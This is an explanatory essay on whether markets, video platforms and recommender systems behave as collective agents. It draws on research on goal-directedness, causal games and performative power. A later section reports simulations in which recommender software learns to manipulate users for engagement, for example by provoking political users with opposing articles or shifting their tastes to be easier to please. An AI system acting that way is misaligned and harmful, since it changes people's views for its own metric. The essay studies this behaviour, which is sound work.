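A market that doesn't resemble any textbook consumer could still have some other kind of utility function. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, argued in an earlier essay that markets generally have no utility function. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Nate Soares, illustrates the argument with two traders. Soares based the dialogue on Wentworth's public debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and on his own conversation with Wentworth the next morning. The dialogue's numbers contain a calculus error, but the argument works with corrected numbers.

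Alice keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and one-third in mushrooms, while Bob does the reverse. In effect, Alice ranks her possible holdings by peppers² × mushrooms and Bob ranks his by peppers × mushrooms². A mushroom costs three peppers. Someone offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, to take or leave as a whole.

Suppose Alice has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob has hardly anything, so the decision is up to Alice. Accepting would multiply her peppers by 1.5 and halve her mushrooms. Her score would be multiplied by 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.125, so she accepts. Now suppose Bob is the rich one, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. Accepting would triple his peppers and halve his mushrooms. His score would be multiplied by 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so he refuses. The market price is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on who is rich, so an observer who sees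 only prices cannot tell whether the market will accept.

Soares replies that the market could have preferences about who owns what, not just about total quantities. Wentworth then supposes the market gets two offers. Under one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, but accepting both would have left Alice 2 peppers better off and Bob no worse off. An agent that wanted peppers and mushrooms would not turn down this gain.

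Soares answers that sensible traders wouldn't turn it down either. They would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob one of her peppers. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth says Soares convinced him the earlier argument was wrong. Traders who keep blocking each other's gains have a reason to sign a contract in advance about who will give way, using a lottery if necessary to make it fair. Once they have made every agreement worth making, they will choose like one agent with a utility function.

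This argument assumes that the traders expect the same offers, and the essay admits that they might fail to reach a bargain. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, one reader objected that the argument considers only traders who judge each offer without thinking about later ones. Traders who look ahead could accept a worse position now to reach a better one later, without ever settling on a complete ranking. Wentworth was also unsure how far the argument applies to less capable agents.

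A platform's users are far from signing such a contract, because millions of uploaders have no practical way to agree on who will film taps and who will film tiles. But *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a third party could arrange the contract in return for a share of the gains. The company behind a platform is well placed to do this, since every user has already accepted its terms. If such a market does come to act like an agent, it may be because someone organised it.

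### Traders who bid at random

A market can be orderly without having a goal, and apparently without clever traders. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that made random offers. The market was a *double auction*, in which both buyers and sellers can name prices and a sale takes place when a bid meets an asking price.

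Suppose a buyer values an item at £10 and a seller can supply it for £4. Their programs choose prices at random, but the buyer's program never bids more than £10 and the seller's program never asks for less than £4. If they trade at £7, each gains £3. If they trade at £9, the buyer gains £1 and the seller gains £5. Either way, the total gain is £6.

Gode and Sunder measured a market's efficiency by comparing the total gains from its trades with the largest gains possible. Random traders brought efficiency close to 100 per cent when the limits on bids and asking prices were in place. They do well because no trade can produce a loss, and because buyers who value the item most tend to bid more and so are more likely to get it. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) found in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* that the result also holds in a model of a whole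 economy with two goods.

Gode and Sunder attributed the market's efficiency to the rules of the auction and concluded that traders need not seek profit. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the limits that prevent losing trades are not part of those rules. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the item is worth to her, because he doesn't know that value. A program that never makes a losing trade already has some concern for profit built in. When Gode and Sunder removed the limits, the market was no longer efficient.

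Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices settle down. In their simulations of random traders, prices in a typical trading period had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged if successive buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 for a contract. A simple program that learned from earlier bids and sales did about as well as people, with a standard deviation of 1.74.

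The result also depends on what happens to outstanding offers after a sale. In Gode and Sunder's market, each sale cancelled all the other offers, so traders who had named a price nobody would accept soon got another try. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) ran 500 simulations with 200 random traders under this rule and compared them with simulations in which offers stayed in place. Average efficiency was 91 per cent with cancellation and 50 per cent without it, and the least efficient market with cancellation still did better than the most efficient one without it.

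So Gode and Sunder were right that a market can be efficient without clever participants, but it needs traders who refuse to trade at a loss and rules that give them enough chances to trade. This weakens any argument that a platform's impressive results show an intelligence behind them. It is also doubtful that efficiency is the market's own goal, because when LiCalzi and colleagues changed the cancellation rule, nearly half the gains disappeared and nothing in the market tried to recover them.

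### What changes when software has the objective

By setting the rules of an online auction, the company that runs it decides which goal the participants' choices will serve. Suppose a seller no longer wants a lamp, and the only bidder is equally likely to be willing to pay £20 or £60. If the minimum price is £20, the lamp always sells, for £20. If the minimum is £60, it sells only half the time but brings in £30 on average. The lower minimum ensures that the lamp goes to someone who wants it more than the seller does, while the higher one raises more money. The bidder is equally selfish under both rules, so an observer can't tell from her motives which goal the auction serves.

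Ride-hailing companies use similar incentives. If too many drivers wait at the same station, they compete for its passengers, much as the drivers on road A compete for space. A higher fare in a suburb with few cars draws some of them away, like the council's toll in reverse. Drivers may also refuse short trips that are inconvenient for them but useful to passengers. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that companies such as Uber and Lyft track how often drivers accept and cancel trips and how passengers rate them, and can use these records to reward or penalise drivers. Ratings also affect income on eBay, where top-rated sellers can get about 3 per cent more for the same item.

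The company can also have software assign the trips. Suppose one driver is 1 minute from Priya and 2 minutes from Quentin, and another is 2 minutes from Priya and 9 minutes from Quentin. If the first driver takes the nearer passenger, Priya, the second has to drive 9 minutes to Quentin, so the two pickups take a total of 10 minutes. Software that minimises the total sends the first driver to Quentin and the second to Priya, which takes 4 minutes. The first driver would not have chosen Quentin herself. Unlike the friends with the old messaging app, the software can change two people's choices at once, so it isn't limited to the best that each can do alone.

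A coded objective also removes the cycle among the three viewers. If the video site ranks videos by average viewing time, football gets 7 minutes, cooking 6 and tiling 5. Averages can always be put in order, so the software has a consistent ranking even though the viewers as a group do not. But two of the three viewers would watch tiling for longer than football, which comes first only because Ben would watch so much of it. The software settles the disagreement by applying a rule that someone at the company chose, not by discovering what the viewers collectively want.

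The software and its users together may not maximize viewing time, because the software can rank only what uploaders have made. Suppose people will watch 90 hours of videos about taps each week, however many are made, and 25 hours about tiling if anyone makes one. Three uploaders all film taps, and the site divides the audience equally, so each gets 30 hours. An uploader who switched to tiling would get 25, so nobody switches. Viewers watch 90 hours a week when they could watch 115, and ranking the tap videos better won't make up the difference.

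If the company pays a bonus worth 6 hours of viewing to anyone who covers a neglected subject, an uploader who switches to tiling gets the equivalent of 31 hours and keeps covering it. Total viewing rises to 115 hours. The software was optimizing for viewing time all along, but the uploaders' choices did not serve that goal until the company paid them to cover neglected subjects.

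## Testing for a collective agent by intervention

If the video site's longest videos also hold people longest and earn the most, its records fit the goals of maximizing video length, minutes watched and revenue equally well. They also fit a *constant utility function*, under which the site is indifferent between all outcomes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that this description avoids false predictions only by making no substantive predictions.

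An observer can learn more from an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see how the rest responds. If such a change puts people off long videos and the site keeps showing those videos anyway, it was probably not trying to increase viewing time.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions had different effects. Doing something well is not enough. In their example, a rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it.

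Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips and lands on the side it didn't choose. By choosing the right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to find out, it will start choosing the left. It should also choose the left if she keeps the cheese mostly on the right but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would get the cheese just as often as the real one until she made one of these changes.

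The criterion can also distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse cares where it lands only because of the cheese. If the experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether to give it cheese, wherever it landed, the mouse would have no reason to take the ice into account. Now suppose advertisers paid the video site's company a flat fee, however long people watched. The system would stop adjusting to whatever keeps people watching if it pursued minutes watched only for the sake of revenue, but would keep adjusting if it pursued them for their own sake.

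Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, although Cristianini and colleagues called thermostats autonomous agents. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, and will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, most trained software won't adapt once it has stopped learning, but the software and its training process together will. By this criterion, the video site's software is an agent if it automatically retrains on new viewing records, but probably not if the engineers freeze it. If a manager has to approve each round of retraining, the agent includes part of the company.

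Surprisingly, the criterion can also count a recommender system as influencing users in a goal-directed way despite a safety measure meant to remove its incentive to do so. Some researchers worry that a system trained to get clicks will push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. One suggestion is to train it on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually build such models from past clicks. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the clicks would change, which would change the model and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which is the criterion's sign of goal-directed influence.

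The method's result depends on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves out an agent's real goal, the method will identify something that leads to that goal as the goal itself. For example, an observer who has no figures for revenue could conclude that minutes are the company's goal. The method also assumes that she can change how each part of the system works, that the agents can find out about the change, and that they respond in the best possible way. Those assumptions are hard to meet on a site with millions of users. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, didn't seem worried about this. Commenting on a post by zac_kenton on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he wrote that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant".

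### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

Kenton and colleagues' test determines only whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, that measures how much a suspected goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who suspects that it wants the cheese first works out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of skill, from hopeless to perfect. At each level, she assumes that its behaviour is as random as that level of success allows, which is the "maximum entropy" in the name. She then picks the level that best predicts the real mouse, here 80%, and compares its predictions with those of a coin toss. Using natural logarithms,

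score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. For the goal of showing the video that people will watch longer, the video site scores about 0.37 per choice if it shows that video in 90% of its choices.

The score is always 0 for two of the empty goals that an observer could otherwise attribute to anything. One is a constant utility function, which predicts no better than chance. The other is any goal that the system cannot affect, such as a sunrise when the system is a rock.

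However, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a negative score if this seems wrong. Easy goals get low scores. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal square near a cliff. The best possible behaviour scored lower each time the researchers enlarged the goal, from one square to two, three and then four, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Any system that follows a fixed rule can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the observer has to look at outcomes such as minutes watched, not at the list of videos.

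The score can also mislead when conditions change. Like the ten tests of a recommender system, it cannot distinguish the rule "show the longer video" from the pursuit of viewing time when both lead to the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues say that applying their measure to the results of interventions might solve this, but leave this to future work. Their present method already requires trying out different behaviour in the system's surroundings, so nobody can calculate the score from records alone.

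### When a group can stand in for one agent

Neither method was designed for groups. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if one can predict its joint behaviour, including when someone intervenes, by treating the group as a single rational, goal-directed agent. They don't require its members to share intentions or to know that the others exist.

They describe the members with a *causal game*, a type of model that Lewis Hammond and colleagues developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). It is a diagram of what affects what, and its variables are decisions, chance events, and payoffs that the decision-makers want. A second layer contains the rule behind each variable, such as how viewers react to a video or how the software picks one. An experimenter can change a rule before the agents settle on how to act, when they can still adapt, or afterwards, when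 they cannot. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to changes that only some of the agents can see. For example, the company could raise its payments to uploaders without the change registering in the ranking model.

The second ingredient is *causal abstraction*, which means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that still predicts the effects of interventions correctly. The observer needs one way to translate detailed outcomes into summary outcomes, and another to translate interventions in the detailed model into interventions in the simple one. She can then intervene in the detailed model, let everything settle, and summarise the result, or she can summarise first and make the corresponding intervention in the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction only if both methods give the same result for every intervention she can translate.

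The four drivers who choose between two roads pass this test. The simple model replaces them with one agent who decides how many cars, n, to send down road A to minimise the potential, a number that falls whenever a driver shortens her own trip. Suppose a bypass cuts the trip on road B from 4 minutes to 2. In the detailed model, the drivers settle with one or two of them on road A. In the simple model, the potential becomes n(n + 1)/2 + 2(4 − n), which is lowest, at 7, when n is 1 or 2. The two models agree, as they do for any other trip time on road B. If the single agent minimised total driving time instead, the models would disagree even before the bypass, because the agent would send two cars down road A while the drivers settle with three or four there.

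### A pair that pursues what neither part pursues

Many learning systems consist of an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is to predict rewards accurately, so it gains nothing from larger ones. Neither part is therefore trying to maximise reward, but the system as a whole seems to be.

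The video site's software works in much the same way if one part, the critic, predicts viewing time and another, the actor, shows the video with the highest prediction. In the site's choice between football highlights and a lecture, the highlights averaged two minutes of viewing per showing and the lecture averaged three. The critic learns these averages and the actor shows the lecture. If viewers then become half as likely to click on the lecture, its average falls to a minute and a half. Once the critic has learned this, the actor switches to the football. A single agent that wanted viewing time would have made the same switch.

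Kenton and colleagues suggested that a model with one agent could describe an actor and critic, but they didn't explain why this would be legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it is legitimate in a simple case with one decision between two actions. The actor and critic together choose the action that a single reward-maximising agent would choose, whatever probabilities the experimenter sets for where each action leads and what reward follows.

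Whether the actor and critic behave like one agent depends on which parts the experimenter is free to change. They do when the world around them changes, but may not when she intervenes on the pair itself. If she holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor will keep showing the lecture after viewers have lost interest in it, because it responds to viewers only through the critic. If she alters the critic so that it overrates cookery, the site will show cookery, and the model with one agent can't represent this change because it doesn't contain a critic.

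Treating only one part of a system as the agent can also hide the incentives of the whole. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised as a problem, in which the critic is the only agent. Standard analysis of this diagram would imply that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's only goal is accuracy. That conclusion would be badly wrong for a system that pushes viewers towards whatever keeps them watching longest.

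### A shared goal is not enough

Agents who want the same thing may not count as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show why with a game that has the same payoffs as the two friends' choice of messaging app. The friends' interests coincide completely, but they can get stuck on the old app, which a single agent with their goal would never choose. The two routes give different results, so the friends are not a collective agent.

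They would be a collective agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would respond in the best way. Both would then pick the new app. So whether a group is a collective agent can depend on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

Kenton and colleagues' method errs in the other direction. When they applied it to a robot helping a human get what the human wanted, it classified all the decisions as those of one agent. They treat this as a fault to correct in later work. An observer of a platform could easily make the same mistake with a thousand uploaders who are paid from one pot but have never spoken to one another.

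### When the parts cannot add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result (Proposition 16) that rules out collective agency in some cases. It concerns a *non-trivial* agent, one that changes how it responds to the same information in at least two different circumstances. Without this condition, even a rock would count as an agent, given a constant utility function. Even with it, anything that reacts at all fits a constant utility function, so the observer still has to name a goal that some actions serve better than others.

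The result depends on three assumptions. First, every change the observer can make in the simple model must correspond to some change she could make in the detailed one. Second, the parts that make up the suspected agent must follow rules that stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system. Third, the summary must preserve every difference in what those parts respond to. If all three hold, the suspected agent is at most a trivial agent.

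To see why, take any two circumstances in the simple model. The first assumption means that the observer can produce both in the detailed model. The second means that the parts follow the same rules in both, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The third means that this is still true after summarising. The suspected agent therefore behaves by the same fixed rule in any two circumstances, so it never adapts.

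The third assumption prevents a fixed rule from looking like an adaptive one. Suppose a program always shows long videos to relaxed viewers and short ones to viewers in a hurry. If the observer's summary leaves out viewers' moods, the program will seem to change its policy every summer, when more people are on holiday.

Gode and Sunder's random traders are a good example of parts with fixed rules, because they keep bidding at random within their limits whatever the effects. As long as the summary keeps what each trader responds to, no agent appears at the level of the market, however efficient the market is. The proposition is less useful for a video site, because its uploaders adapt and its software retrains. It also doesn't work in reverse, since adaptive parts may form a collective agent or may just be several agents.

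### Five countries and three ways of voting

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total, and they differ in how much they care about each. They asked whether an observer can replace the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's.

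They compared three voting rules. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, citizens report how much they gain and lose, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under *median voting*, the middle vote wins. Under a *random dictator*, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country.

As their intervention, Jørgensen and colleagues reduced the citizens' benefits from pollution by varying amounts, as a tax might. For each set of reductions, they calculated where the citizens' votes would settle. They also trained a neural network on 1,000 such sets to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the preferences of the five imaginary agents, and calculated where those agents would settle. They then compared the two results on 500 new sets. The baseline was a forecast that pollution would stay as it was before the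 intervention.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was expected because citizens' total benefit has the same form as each citizen's preferences, so a country that maximises this total is exactly one agent of the kind the model assumes. The small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is a better test because the middle voter's choices didn't have to look like those of a single consistent agent, though they nearly did.

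The random dictator rule is harder to interpret. A country's apparent goal changes with every draw, which is a good reason not to treat it as one agent. But no single forecast can predict the result of a lottery, and even the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, so a large error may show only that a group is unpredictable.

The baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, is also easy to beat. The model with countries as agents predicts much better than this baseline in the simulation. But under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each country's pollution changes linearly with the citizens' benefits, so a linear formula without agents would predict just as well as the model. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity ahead of realism.

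### A test for a video platform

A company could use these ideas to find out what kind of agent, if any, its video site is. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers.

The company picks four similar regions, each with its own language, uploaders and viewers. It uses whole regions because a test on one viewer in a hundred would hardly affect an uploader's audience, so he would have no reason to respond. In all four regions, people watch for an average of 60 minutes an evening. The company then makes every cooking video stop after three minutes until the viewer presses a button. Many viewers don't press it, and average viewing falls to 48 minutes.

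The regions differ in which parts can adapt. In two of them, engineers freeze the software by stopping all updates to the model and to viewers' records. In two, the site shows only videos from before the test, so uploaders cannot help. The managers promise to leave all four alone for three months.

| Software | Videos | Minutes if the software is the agent | Minutes if the software and users are the agent |
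|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | old only | 48 | 48 |
| retrains daily | old only | 57 | 50 |
| frozen | old and new | 49 | 50 |
| retrains daily | old and new | 58 | 58 |

In the third column, the software recovers most of the lost viewing by itself, probably within days, by showing other videos. The uploaders add very little, so there is no need to count them as part of the agent. In the last column, neither the software nor the uploaders can do much alone. Viewing recovers over several weeks, as uploaders make new kinds of videos and the software finds audiences for them.

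That second pattern would favour the software with its users as the agent, but it wouldn't be enough. Uploaders who each want views, on a site that ranks by viewing time, might produce the same recovery without forming one agent. The company would need to make a further change for which the two descriptions predict different results. For instance, it could create a demand for videos about tiling that is large enough to raise total viewing but too small to tempt any uploader away from taps. A single agent that pursued viewing time would have somebody cover tiling, whereas separate uploaders would not. If nobody covered it, the software with its users would have failed the test.

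The next step is to test whether the company is the agent by changing what earns revenue. Suppose advertisers in one region start paying only when a viewer buys something. If the site keeps promoting whatever people watch longest until managers see the accounts and order a new objective, the system as a whole has adjusted to revenue through the company. This favours treating the company as the agent that pursues revenue, while the software remains an agent that pursues watch time. If the software already learns from revenue, it may shift towards videos that sell things before any manager notices, which would make a much better case for treating the software itself as an agent that pursues revenue.

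How fast the site adjusts is weak evidence of which part is responsible, because a manager can order a change overnight and software can take weeks to learn. A more reliable test is to hold one part fixed and see whether the site still adjusts.

The company would also have to decide when to measure. Jørgensen and colleagues model where agents end up once they have settled, not how they learn, and note that learning agents can cycle. The uploader who wants a subject to himself and the copycat who follows him never settle. If many uploaders behave like them, viewing could be 58 minutes after three months and 52 a month later, without any intervention in between.

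## What recommendation systems do to reach their targets

A video site can keep a woman watching for longer by finding videos that suit her better, or by changing her tastes until she likes the kind of video that people watch for hours. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls the first *learning* and the second *steering*. Both can raise the number of minutes watched, so we can't tell from that number alone which is happening. There is good evidence that deployed recommender systems pursue targets like this one. The evidence that they steer people to reach those targets is much weaker, and the clearest examples come from simulations.

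### Ranking for tonight and ranking for the month

YouTube's recommender system ranked videos by expected watch time, according to the 2016 paper by Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin that Cristianini and colleagues relied on. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

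Recommendation models have changed a great deal since 2016, and some now include large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The measures used to evaluate them have changed less. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), who work at Spotify, note in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that the field's dominant measures, such as the share of suggestions that people click on, still mainly capture engagement.

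A system that shows whatever scores highest for the next viewing is *myopic*. The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and learns from the total reward that follows over time. It learns a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Suppose a viewer would watch a repair guide for 5 minutes tonight and another for 5 minutes tomorrow. She would watch the first episode of a drama for only 3 minutes tonight, but it would interest her enough to watch the next one for 8 minutes tomorrow. A myopic system shows her the repair guide, while a system that adds up both evenings shows her the drama, because it brings in 11 minutes instead of 10.

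Such systems usually give later rewards less weight. If a minute tomorrow counts for 90 per cent of a minute tonight, the drama still scores higher than the guide, by 10.2 to 9.5. If it counts for half, the guide scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. The scores would be the same if the drama were a series of conspiracy videos, because the reward counts only minutes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that reinforcement learning has become more common in recommender systems, with work by YouTube and Meta among others. But a company can favour long-run effects on its users without reinforcement learning. Engineers often compare two ranking rules by testing each on a random sample of users and keeping the one that brings more people back. Even if both rules are designed only to get the next click, the engineers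 will tend to keep one that happens to change people in a way that makes them return, perhaps without knowing why it did better.

### Software that profits from changing its users

Suppose engineers train twenty copies of a recommender, each only to predict the next click. Every so often, they replace the four worst copies with duplicates of the four best and make small random changes to the settings. No copy plans beyond the next click, but one that happens to make its users more predictable will score better by the time the engineers choose, so they are more likely to duplicate it.

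Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this method, called population-based training, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when software would cause one just to improve its own score.

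In the simplest test, the software guesses two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, if the software guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the other number in the next. Software trained in the ordinary way almost never guessed above 0.5, but software trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

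A second test has the software play against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. Software that maximizes only its present score should always defect, and ordinary training produced software that did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, although nobody had asked for software that plans ahead. Another standard method, which does not select between copies, also produced cooperation in three of five runs. Software trained this way usually repeated its last move, so it tended to credit its current cooperation with points it had earned by cooperating in the previous round.

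Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Seeing an article at the top of the page always made a reader more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. At the same level of accuracy, readers changed more with population-based training than without it, but only once accuracy had passed about 60 per cent. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence on readers.

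*Context swapping* is meant to remove the incentive to change users. It moves each copy to a different group of users at every step, so that when one copy changes its users, the next copy gets the benefit. The method worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

A policy that looks ahead can find the same opportunity more directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define *user tampering* by comparing the actual system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what people like. If the two would recommend different things, the actual system is exploiting its influence on its users. Kenton and colleagues test for an agent in a similar way, by checking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

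Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a site that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposite side make a user more attached to their own side, an effect they based on research into real social media users. The chance of a click never exceeds 75 per cent.

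Provoking this user could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised the chance of a left-wing click to 75 per cent, those ten would get one click and the remaining twenty, all left-wing, would get 15, for a total of 16. The software learned a strategy of this kind for both left-wing and right-wing users. It used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side a user was on, showed mostly articles from the other side in the second quarter, and then showed articles the user now liked more than before. It did not provoke centrists, because they did not respond to provocation. It also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

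A much cruder rule earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the software kept learning to provoke people when it could have done about as well without provoking them. It also means deliberate provocation gained very little, even in a simulation designed to allow it. On a real site, where people are harder to read and can leave, the gain could easily be zero.

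Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic policy with one trained by reinforcement learning. Their simulated users' preferences tended to drift towards whatever was easiest to satisfy, following an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them more rewarding to serve. The table shows how the recommended items scored against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if a site had shown them items at random.

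| Policy | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users to a part of the range where they were easy to please. With their original tastes, they would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing. The myopic policy moved them in the same direction, though less far. In the last row, the policy was rewarded for items that would also have suited the other two sets of tastes, and users stayed much closer to where they began. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, to less than the myopic policy achieved, and a company would need a strong reason to accept that.

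In all three studies, the researchers simulated the users and wrote the rules for how recommendations changed them. Krueger and colleagues say the shifts on their simulated news site follow from how they built it, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the software would act on its incentive. These simulations show that software can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it, and that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can be enough to cause this. They cannot show how strongly a real person responds to a month of recommendations, or whether that response benefits the site.

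### How far a platform can move people

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to measure how strongly people respond. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by acting differently. In symbols,

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here n is the number of participants, and the sum runs over all of them. Participant u does z(u) now and would do z_f(u) if the firm took action f. E is the average over chance. The person measuring chooses the participants and how to define distance. For viewers, distance might be the change in minutes spent on radical videos, and for uploaders, the change in the length of what they post.

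Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of radical videos a week. Ranking A would change these to 16, 20 and 24. The changes are 6, 0 and 6, an average of 4. Ranking B would change them to 10, 20 and 36, an average change of 2. If A and B are the site's only options, its performative power is the larger average, 4. But A leaves total viewing at 60 minutes, while B raises it to 66. A firm can therefore have a great deal of power to change what people watch without gaining anything by using it.

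Hardt and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how a firm scores its predictions, a firm with little performative power gains little by taking its influence on people into account. If people hardly respond to what a site does, the site may as well treat their habits as fixed and learn from its existing records. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none, because people can switch between them.

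Measuring the largest possible effect would require trying everything a firm could do, but it must be at least as large as the effect of any one action. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this to study online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random without their noticing. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 of their ordinary searches.

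Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the researchers combined a lower position with the advertisements or shopping boxes that often appear above the results, clicks fell by 66 per cent. The effect of position seemed larger on Bing, but the participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate. The experiment is relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling against the company in 2024.

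If people clicked only according to settled preferences, the order of the results would make no difference, so this is firm evidence that a platform can redirect what real people do. It doesn't show that the people themselves changed, because someone who clicks on the new top result today will probably click on the old one tomorrow if the old order returns. The researchers also rearranged the results themselves, so they measured how Google could affect its users' clicks, not what its software had learned to do.

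*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this line of research, gives the example of a traffic forecast, which may send drivers to a different road even though they still want only to arrive quickly. Researchers have to ask people to find out whether ranking can affect what they want or believe.

### What engagement ranking promotes

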